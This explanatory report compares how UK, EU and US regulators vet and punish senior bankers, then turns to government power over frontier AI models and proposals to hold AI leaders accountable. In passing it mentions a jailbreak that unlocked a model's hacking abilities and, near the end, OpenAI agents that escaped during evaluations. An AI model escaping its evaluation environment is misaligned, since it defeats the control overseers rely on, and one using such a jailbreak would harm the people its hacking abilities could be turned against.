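Two regulators run the present regime, and large banks answer to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets.

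Suppose a bank called Calder wants Joan Whitlock to run its operations and technology. She has spent the past ten years at an online retailer. Calder must satisfy itself that she is suitable before it asks the regulators to approve her.

The fit-and-proper test, a check of whether a person is suitable for senior office, has three parts:

- Honesty, integrity and reputation. Calder obtains a criminal records check and asks Whitlock about past investigations, dismissals and lawsuits.
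- Competence and capability. It compares her experience with the job. She has run large computer systems but knows little about bank payments.
- Financial soundness. It looks for bankruptcy or unpaid debts, which can make a person easier to bribe. A court once ordered Whitlock to pay a builder, and she paid. This should not stop her appointment if she discloses it, though hiding it might.

Calder must also ask for references covering the past six years. Financial companies have to include breaches of conduct rules in the references they give each other, so that a bank cannot quietly pass a bad employee to a competitor. Whitlock's retailer has no such obligation and may confirm only her dates of employment. Calder will therefore know less about her than about a candidate from another bank.

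Next, Calder writes a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the bank she will answer for, such as its computer systems and its contracts with outside suppliers. The bank also keeps a map showing who is responsible for everything else. The regulators require every bank to assign certain duties to a senior manager, including responsibility for the bank's culture and its treatment of whistleblowers.

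Calder then applies, and the regulators have three months to decide. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that the FCA met this deadline in 99.7% of recent cases. The regulators probably won't interview Whitlock, because they interview only about 5% of candidates, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). They can approve her outright, approve her for a limited time, attach a condition such as training in payments, or refuse. If they refuse, she can take the case to a tribunal. The PRA has attached time limits and conditions much less often than it expected to.

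If Whitlock's predecessor leaves suddenly, someone else can fill in without approval. Until April 2026, the bank had to get approval within 12 weeks. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can continue until the regulators decide. If they take three months, an unapproved person could do the job for nearly six months.

Once she starts, Whitlock shares responsibility for the people below her. Calder must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm, such as senior traders, are still fit for their jobs. The regulators do not approve these staff. Almost everyone at the bank must also follow basic conduct rules, including acting with integrity and being open with regulators.

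When Whitlock leaves, her next employer in finance will ask Calder for a reference, which Calder should supply within four weeks. If Calder later discovers that she broke the conduct rules, it has to send a correction.

### Reasonable steps

Suppose Whitlock approves a software upgrade that locks a million customers out of their accounts for a week. To justify a penalty, the regulators would have to show that the bank broke a rule in an area she managed, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. If she had read the test results, questioned the supplier and warned the board about the risks, she would probably be safe.

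The law Parliament passed in 2013 was much tougher, presuming senior managers responsible unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. Banks objected that this made people guilty until they proved their innocence, and Parliament put the burden of proof back on the regulators in 2016, before the presumption took effect. The present rule is fairer to managers, but it also protects careless ones who leave few records of what they knew.

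In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB checked them properly. The regulator did not have to prove dishonesty, and because of the duties the bank had assigned him, Abarca could not easily argue that someone else was responsible for the supplier.

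Since 2016, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. This is the most severe penalty, and it has not yet been used. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might bring the bank down, that it fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and that it caused the failure. A manager who knew about the danger and failed to stop someone else's decision can also be guilty.

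Nobody has been charged with the offence, but there have been few opportunities because no large British bank has collapsed since it took effect. A charge would also be hard to prove. At HBOS, bad lending built up over years and passed through many committees, so a prosecutor would have struggled to find one decision that ruined the bank. The offence might still deter an executive from taking an obvious gamble, but it does very little to prevent a gradual decline in standards.

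### Jes Staley's letter

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015, with the regulators' approval. The next year he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter about someone he had recruited, although banks are supposed to protect whistleblowers. The FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018. They did not conclude that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied, in a letter that Staley had approved, that the two did not have a close relationship and had last been in contact well before he joined the bank. JPMorgan, Staley's former employer, then supplied emails in which he called Epstein one of his most cherished friends. The two had been in touch days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

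Staley left Barclays in November 2021. Two years later the FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and fine him £1.8 million. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears such disputes, and denied meaning to mislead anyone. On 26 June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban and agreed that he had acted without integrity, but it reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

The approval process in 2015 did not uncover the friendship, and a modern reference might not have either, since employers report misconduct at work, not friendships. The duty to be open with regulators was more useful because the FCA could compare one letter with a set of emails, which is far easier than proving that an executive misjudged a risk. But almost six years passed between the letter and the ruling. By then Staley was 68 and had been out of the job for more than three years, so the ban served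 more as a warning to other executives than as protection against him.

### Europe's five criteria

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area and assesses their directors on five criteria:

1. Experience, including both knowledge of banking and practical work.
2. Reputation, which can suffer from an open criminal case as well as a conviction.
3. Conflicts of interest and independence of mind. The ECB asks about loans, business partners and relatives, and also whether the person will stand up to colleagues.
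4. Time. European law generally limits an executive at a large bank to one such job and two non-executive directorships elsewhere.
5. The suitability of the board as a whole.

The last of these catches a problem that the individual tests miss. Seven former lenders might each be excellent candidates even if none of them knows anything about cybersecurity. The ECB can press the bank to fill the next vacancy with someone who does.

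Regulators who assess the board as a whole can also excuse a weak candidate. British officials reasoned similarly when they relied on Flowers' deputies to supply the knowledge he lacked. That might work for one ordinary director among twelve, but a chair decides what the board discusses and has to notice when an executive's answer makes no sense.

| | United Kingdom | European Central Bank | United States |
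|---|---|---|---|
| When regulators check a person | Before appointment | Before or soon after appointment, depending on the country | Usually after suspected misconduct, but beforehand at new or troubled banks |
| What they look for | Honesty, competence, financial soundness | The five criteria above | Misconduct, resulting harm or gain, and dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety |
| What they can do later | Fine or ban the person | Remove a director from the bank | Fine the person or ban them from the industry |

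### Removal in the United States

A healthy American bank can normally appoint a chief executive without asking a regulator. Regulators instead rely on removal and prohibition orders, which remove a person from a bank and ban them from the whole industry. If the person contests an order, the regulator has to prove three things: that the person broke the law, acted unsafely or violated a duty to the bank; that the bank or its depositors suffered, or the person gained; and that the person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

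The best-known case is Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission in order to meet sales targets. The scandal broke in September 2016, and John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned the following month. In January 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty.

An order of this kind punishes what somebody did, so it cannot deal with a vacant post. Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank had no replacement in place for about eight months. The bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors had tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Under Britain's 12-week rule at the time, anyone covering the job for that long would have needed approval, so the bank would at least have had to name someone.

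Hiring a new risk officer sooner would probably not have saved the bank. It had bought most of the bonds while the previous one was still at work. Its managers had responded to worrying forecasts by changing the assumptions behind them, and they could have ignored an approved risk officer as well. Supervisors had also identified many weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time.

### Scott Bessent on Nvidia

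In November 2026, three days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent judged the company by the standard applied to banks in an interview (Ma, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*). He said that if Nvidia were a bank with the same compliance record, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, would already be inside the company and "a lot of the executives would be removed".

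He was talking about export controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, and its Malaysian subsidiary had reportedly shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips to China over two years. Bessent said it did not matter whether the woman with whom Huang had a relationship was really a spy. He wanted to know whether Nvidia had used shell companies to get around the rules, and whether the failures had started with junior staff, middle management or top executives.

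A British bank's map of responsibilities would have named the senior manager in charge of compliance, which would have given investigators part of the answer. They would still have had to find out what that person knew.

Bessent was probably too optimistic about speed. The OCC could have sent in examiners at once, but it took more than three years to ban Stumpf, and nobody had yet established what Nvidia's executives knew about Megaspeed. Bank regulators sometimes remove people faster by speaking to the board. In July 2012 the governor of the Bank of England told Barclays' chair that Bob Diamond, the chief executive, no longer had the regulators' confidence, and Diamond resigned. Boards listen because they need a regulator's goodwill for many other things. But an executive removed this way gets no hearing and no chance to appeal.

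The law forbids the treasury secretary to intervene in the OCC's individual cases, but the president can dismiss the Comptroller, who runs the agency. President Trump lobbied for Huang's return a week after Bessent's interview. If the OCC had supervised Nvidia, the Comptroller would have had to decide whether to remove a man whom the president wanted back.

### Whether the British regime changes conduct

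The PRA surveyed banks and insurers for its 2020 evaluation. Among those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour. Some described better handovers between executives and clearer duties for directors.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because few people would tell their own regulator that its main reform had achieved nothing. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason. Reid also notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the 1,500 covered.

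A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees have less reason to overstate the regime's benefits. But the group surveyed also changed in those years, and attitudes might have improved anyway as the financial crisis receded.

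Supervisors seem to value the rules mainly as a way to get problems fixed. About 70% of them told the PRA that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. After a meeting with a bank, they increasingly ask which senior manager will fix a problem. The manager who is named then has a reason to act even if she never expects a fine.

Formal penalties have been rare. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* describes Staley's 2018 fine as the only enforcement action in those seven years, though the Abarca case followed in 2023. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017 and closed 35, and that only two people had received final notices, the documents that impose a penalty. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, reports 26 open investigations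 into individuals, 23 of which involved senior managers.

A manager's chance of being penalized is therefore tiny. But an investigation is unpleasant even if it ends without a penalty, and it can keep a manager from getting another job for years. This probably deters some misconduct, though it also harms innocent managers.

Banks rarely report misconduct by senior people. They must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, by a formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers. Senior managers held some 7,850 approved roles in all, so this is roughly one report a year for every 2,200 roles. From 2014 to 2018, firms told the PRA of nearly 400 events that had led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The periods differ and a bonus can fall without anyone breaking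 a conduct rule, but the gap suggests that some firms avoid calling a failure misconduct.

### Refusals and withdrawals

In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. Firms withdrew 98. By the end of that year, the PRA had never formally refused an application under the regime.

That could mean the check stops nobody. It could also mean that banks screen candidates carefully because they know an official will read the application, or that they withdraw a candidate after learning privately that a refusal is likely. Withdrawals made up about 8% of the applications that ended in approval or withdrawal, but some of these candidates may have taken another job. Because the reasons for withdrawal aren't published, the number of people the PRA kept out that year could be anywhere from none to 98. This range excludes the people whom banks decided not to put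 forward, since nobody can count them.

When a candidate withdraws privately, the candidate avoids embarrassment and the regulator avoids a fight, but outsiders can't check whether the regulator was right. There is also no formal refusal to appeal, and appeals can force a regulator to re-examine its process. In 2024 an appeals tribunal overturned the Central Bank of Ireland's decision to reject a candidate for investment fund directorships, after finding that the bank had treated the candidate unfairly. The bank then had to review how it ran interviews and reached decisions.

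### Good candidates and outsiders

Personal liability may deter careful executives more than reckless ones. A careful executive who could earn the same at a software company has reason to avoid a job in which somebody else's mistake might lead to a four-year investigation. The regime could therefore make the pool of applicants worse even while it improves the behaviour of those who take the jobs.

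Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed. Some had trouble attracting candidates from information technology and digital services, partly because every industry wanted them. The PRA also heard that firms might replace an executive with someone from a similar background because the regulators had already approved one person like that. It had too little data to say whether this was happening. Whitlock's case suggests why firms might do this, since her thin references and gaps in banking knowledge would make her application more work than a rival's, though she might be better at preventing the next computer failure.

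References can also be too harsh. Firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, even though people can learn from a mistake. An employee who expects one recorded error to follow her for six years may try to hide it from the bank, which needs to hear about errors early.

Another danger is box-ticking, where a manager protects herself by collecting minutes, sign-offs and consultants' reports that show she took reasonable steps, whether or not the bank is any safer. Some of that paperwork is useful, since writing down who checked a system makes it harder to skip the check. It is wasteful when people produce it for a future investigator and no one at the bank uses it. In the PRA's survey, 97% of firms said the regime had become part of their normal work to at least some degree, but a firm that was only ticking boxes might have given the same answer.

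### Cutting the regime back

The British government decided in 2025 that the regime cost too much. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* presents changes to the regime as a way to help the economy grow while keeping individuals accountable.

The first changes, in April 2026, were modest. Besides relaxing the 12-week rule, the FCA made criminal records checks valid for six months instead of three and let firms combine yearly certification with ordinary staff appraisals. Firms may now wait up to six months before telling the regulators about changes to a statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in the meantime, the regulators' copy may name the wrong person, although the firm must still keep an accurate copy.

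Bigger changes need a new law. The government confirmed in April that it would remove certification from the statute and require prior approval for fewer jobs, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). A bill to do this reached the House of Lords on 19 May (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026).

On 22 October the regulators published detailed proposals to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. For some senior jobs, a firm would only have to notify the regulators of its choice. Firms would still have to vet everyone, and senior managers appointed this way would keep the same duties. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them.

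At that rate, six and a half years of savings would equal the Co-operative Bank's £1.5 billion shortfall, so the rules that the regulators want to drop would have to prevent a failure of that size every six or seven years to be worth their cost. That seems a lot to expect of an annual certificate, particularly since employers would still have to check their staff without it. But the comparison leaves out customers who lose money to a dishonest adviser, and certification may protect them more than it protects whole banks.

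The regime's history also gives some support for cutting the list of jobs that need approval. Before 2016 the regulators had to approve people for about 14,800 senior roles at banks and insurers, nearly twice the later number, and critics thought this distracted the regulators from the most important appointments. Ireland's central bank also plans a 60% cut in the roles that need its approval, after an external review found its list much longer than those of other countries, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026).

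Notification is a bigger step, because a regulator who objects has to act against someone already in the job. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could become senior managers. The FCA accepts that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and expects the duties on firms and senior managers to make up for this. It has rarely penalised anyone for neglecting those duties, so it would probably need to investigate faster and punish more often for this to work. The regulators want the new rules to take effect in the second half of 2027, if Parliament passes the bill.

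## Governments: officials who can block or direct a frontier model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off its two newest models. Officials who can do this control frontier AI systems, just as chief executives do. But nobody picked them for that work, and Congress had not passed a law telling them how to do it. Anthropic also had no tribunal to hear its case, unlike a British banker whom regulators reject.

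### Eighteen days in June

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, or to Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and did so that night.

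The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one specific case, and that it would probably also work on rival models the department had not acted against, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly issued the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about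 computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad.

If they used that law, Anthropic had little chance of a neutral hearing, because appeals under the department's regulations go to one of its own under secretaries, and Congress exempted decisions under the act from most ordinary court review.

The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). By then, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. Two days later OpenAI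 began a limited release, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was also restricting its new models to approved customers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI scheduled a public launch for 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official cited Trump's 2 June executive order, which rules out compulsory federal licensing of AI models and makes government testing voluntary.

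According to the official, OpenAI had formal control of its release throughout. But its executives had seen Anthropic lose two models less than two weeks earlier, so they had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. An informal request also gives a company no decision to appeal, since officials can say they never made one. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A third company would have learned very little from those negotiations about how to get its own model approved.

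### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

Anthropic and the US government have already disputed who may direct how a model is used. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged this in court.

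The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that, under its terms, Congress and the courts would set the limits on how the military used AI, whereas Anthropic's exceptions came from unelected executives. But legislators have written few laws about AI weapons or AI surveillance, so "lawful" may permit a great deal. In any case, a customer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon went further by restricting what its contractors could use.

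This history made the June order look like retaliation. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The request to OpenAI is evidence against pure retaliation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and its model had similar abilities. OpenAI was treated more gently, since officials talked to it before launch instead of ordering it to shut down a product already in use. But it had also been showing them its model for weeks. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

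Chinese officials have shown they can pressure a company's founder directly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant, and Ma stayed out of public view until January. Regulators had real worries about Ant's lending, but other founders could see the risk of speaking up. Since 2023 China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public.

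### Who would run a regulator

After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October a bill the company had drafted leaked to the press, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. By December there were several detailed proposals for a legal process to block unsafe models. Most of the debate concerned the regulator's powers, and much less concerned the people in charge.

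| Proposal | Form | Who would test models | Who could dismiss the person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Private body under federal supervision | The body itself | Its board, if it copies FINRA |
| Treasury-backed plan | Private body under the SEC | Probably the body itself | Its board, if it copies FINRA |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Office in the Commerce Department | Licensed private organisations | The commerce secretary |
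| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent private organisations | Probably the president, directly or through the commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside the companies | The president, who can dismiss the commerce secretary |

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his proposal on 14 July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could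 deploy it in the United States.

The leading AI companies would fund the body Hassabis proposes. Most of its board would be independent, and he wants it to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize. According to Fortune (2026), he would also include people from the open-source community, which develops models anyone can download. Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, complains that such proposals include few of the details that would determine whether the body works. Reports of Hassabis's plan include no term length or procedure for removing board members.

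Days later Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped to develop a similar plan, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The new body would report to the SEC. Thomas says the SEC has more experience supervising such bodies than any other agency but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The reports do not cover who would appoint the head or how long that person would serve. At FINRA the board picks the chief executive, and the SEC can, after a hearing, remove an officer or director who has wilfully broken the rules or abused their authority. A plan that copied this for-cause removal would give the head more protection than any official in the Commerce Department would have.

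*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three bills in Congress would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, a new under secretary for AI security would write the detailed rules and license the private organisations that check developers. The commerce secretary would appoint this person, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), who co-wrote the bill. The Senate would have no vote, although it confirms the department's other under secretaries. Whoever appoints such an officer can normally dismiss them too, unless a statute provides otherwise, so the commerce secretary alone could have replaced the country's main AI regulator.

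The Office of Rep. Trahan also summarised an earlier draft, which gave CAISI's director much of this work and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a full year's funding would pay for about a hundred of them. He prefers a private body partly because federal pay rules would not allow such salaries.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would let the commerce secretary block a release. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, and most of its other measures after 18 months. Whatever terms of office either bill sets, the president could probably dismiss the people who ran these schemes under the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

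Government officials at least have to obey rules on conflicts of interest. Federal law makes it a crime for them to take part in decisions that affect their own investments or a company with which they are negotiating a job. The president is exempt. Employees of a private body are not federal officials, so whoever set up the Hassabis or Treasury version would have to write equivalent rules from the start.

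### Voters or independence

The argument for political control starts from Paul Tucker's condition that officials whom voters cannot remove should not make major choices about values. Blocking a model can be such a choice because it may protect hospitals from hackers but also withholds a useful product from millions of people. Voters can remove a president who gets the balance wrong. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the fullest version of this idea, a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose head would sit in the cabinet.

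Voters can hold an official responsible for a decision only if they know who made it. In June the government kept one order secret and denied that it had made the other decision. Elections are also a crude check, since few people will choose a president by how he handled GPT-5.6. Political control would work better if officials had to publish each decision with their name and reasons, which would also help a company that wanted to appeal.

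The argument for independence is that a ruling party could use approvals to reward its friends without doing anything obviously corrupt. Suppose two companies submit equally dangerous models on the same day, and only one has supported the president. Officials clear the friendly company's model in a week. They ask the other company for more tests, then a meeting, then a second opinion, and approve its model after ten weeks. Each request is defensible, so a court would probably find nothing wrong. But by the time the second model is approved, many customers have signed contracts with the first company. The second company's executives will also be more reluctant to criticise the president.

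Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A fixed term may do little to protect the head of such an agency, as the FAA's history shows. The FAA administrator must have aviation experience and Senate approval, and serves a five-year term. In September 2024 the agency proposed fining SpaceX $633,000 over its rocket launches, and Musk demanded that the administrator, Michael Whitaker, resign. Whitaker had four years left in his term but stepped down on the day Trump took office in January 2025. Nothing public shows that Musk's demand was the reason, but an AI regulator would probably think about Whitaker's case before fining one of Musk's companies.

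Thomas thinks a private board could avoid this problem. He argues that if the president can dismiss the leaders of any supervising agency, independence has to come from the board it oversees. Under his proposal, board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervising agency could reject candidates and would have to approve the budget and every new rule. A company that lost a dispute could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

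The courts might not accept the board's independence. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a nonprofit corporation to oversee auditors and let the SEC appoint its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down their strongest protection against removal. The SEC dismissed the chair in 2021, and another chair left in 2025 at the SEC's request. Thomas's board would mostly choose its own members, which should make it safer than the auditors' regulator. But he also suggests that the law could name the first independent members, and a judge might then treat the board as a government body.

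Making a board independent of the president also makes it less accountable to the voters who elected him. Thomas's board would largely choose its own members, as Anthropic's trust does, and would have power over every frontier developer in the country. The supervising agency could veto the board's rules and write its own if the board failed to act. These powers would protect the public from a bad board, but a president could also use them to help a friend.

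### Industry money

Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists rival executives Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters of Hassabis's idea. They may want a single, competent set of tests, particularly after the confusion of June, and they may also prefer a regulator that depends on their money.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to how credit rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that created a bond paid an agency to rate it. If the agency was too strict, the bank could take its next bond to a competitor, so agencies had a reason to be generous. A single compulsory tester would avoid the worst of this, because AI companies could not switch to another. The danger is greater under a bill that relies on several private testing organisations, if developers can choose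 which one examines them.

The usual reply to the capture objection is that public members can outnumber industry ones. By Thomas's count, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. That majority disappears if one public governor regularly sides with the industry, which ties votes at 11 each. If two do, the industry wins 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues mention the worry that public members' interests can shift over time while the official count stays the same.

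Thomas wants independent governors to have a majority of two or three, and would bar them from having any significant business relationship with a member company. But he would also require each independent candidate to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could therefore block a critic. He defends the requirement by arguing that companies need to respect the people who judge them. This seems a serious drawback, since the public may most need the critics whom companies most want to keep out.

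He also disagrees with Hassabis about Turing Award winners. Because the board would approve rules and settle disputes while its staff designed and ran the tests, he would look for members with judgement and experience of challenging powerful people. Another problem is that some of the best-known prizewinners have worked for the companies they would oversee. Geoffrey Hinton spent a decade at Google, and Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

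Changing the source of funding might do more than changing who votes. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single AI developer could threaten the budget. Even a 0.1 percent levy on Anthropic's spending commitments for the next year, which are mostly for computing, would raise about $70 million. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and use no industry money to define what counts as safe, though AI companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

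Money also affects the testers. If a good examiner costs $1 million a year, most candidates will come from AI companies and could easily go back to them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers that make testing a profession rather than a step towards a job at the company being tested. Neither they nor Thomas proposes a specific cooling-off period.

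## Proposals to vet AI leaders and hold them personally responsible

A British bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a chief executive, and an American company needs a senior manager with a security clearance before it can do secret defence work. Neither rule has an equivalent for frontier AI. Some critics want to name the person responsible for every important decision, or to make executives liable for reckless ones. Others would test leaders' character before they take office.

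### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 (September 2025) applies most fully to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue over $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their "internal governance practices", but they do not have to name anyone as responsible for it. If a company breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the company pays.

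Directors and senior executives appear in one provision. A company must let employees who manage serious risks report dangers internally and anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with anyone accused in it. This modest rule could be useful because a director who has received a warning cannot later claim ignorance, as many British bankers did after 2008.

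New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to give the names of three contacts to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The main contact must receive officials' questions but isn't made responsible for the company's decisions. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must list only those who own at least 50%. Mark Zuckerberg might therefore not be listed, because he controls Meta through extra votes rather than by owning most of it. The company again pays any fines, which can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

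The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to the map of responsibilities that a British bank must keep. A company meets the relevant commitment if it divides the work like this:

| Task | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
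| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Monitoring that work | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Checking that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation in the third row stops a head of product from being the only executive who judges whether the product is safe. But the company decides who is suitable for each task. The closest measure to vetting is one against insider threats. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that companies should test their staff's integrity to check this protection, and the code's definition of an insider threat includes senior management. A company could therefore in principle test its own chief executive, but the testers would probably report to the chief executive.

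None of these three sets of rules includes a test of whether a leader is fit for the job.

### A named person, a stop and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that concern decisions more than the people who make them.

The simplest proposal is to require a written record, made before anyone acts on a decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that a junior engineer could object safely. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed the evaluations during which its agents had escaped. Such a record would have shown who approved resuming them and whether anyone had argued against it.

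Every AI agent would need a record too, with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. Otherwise an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

Naming people as responsible for decisions can make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not how things turned out. This is fairer, but it rewards good paperwork, much as the "reasonable steps" test does for British bankers.

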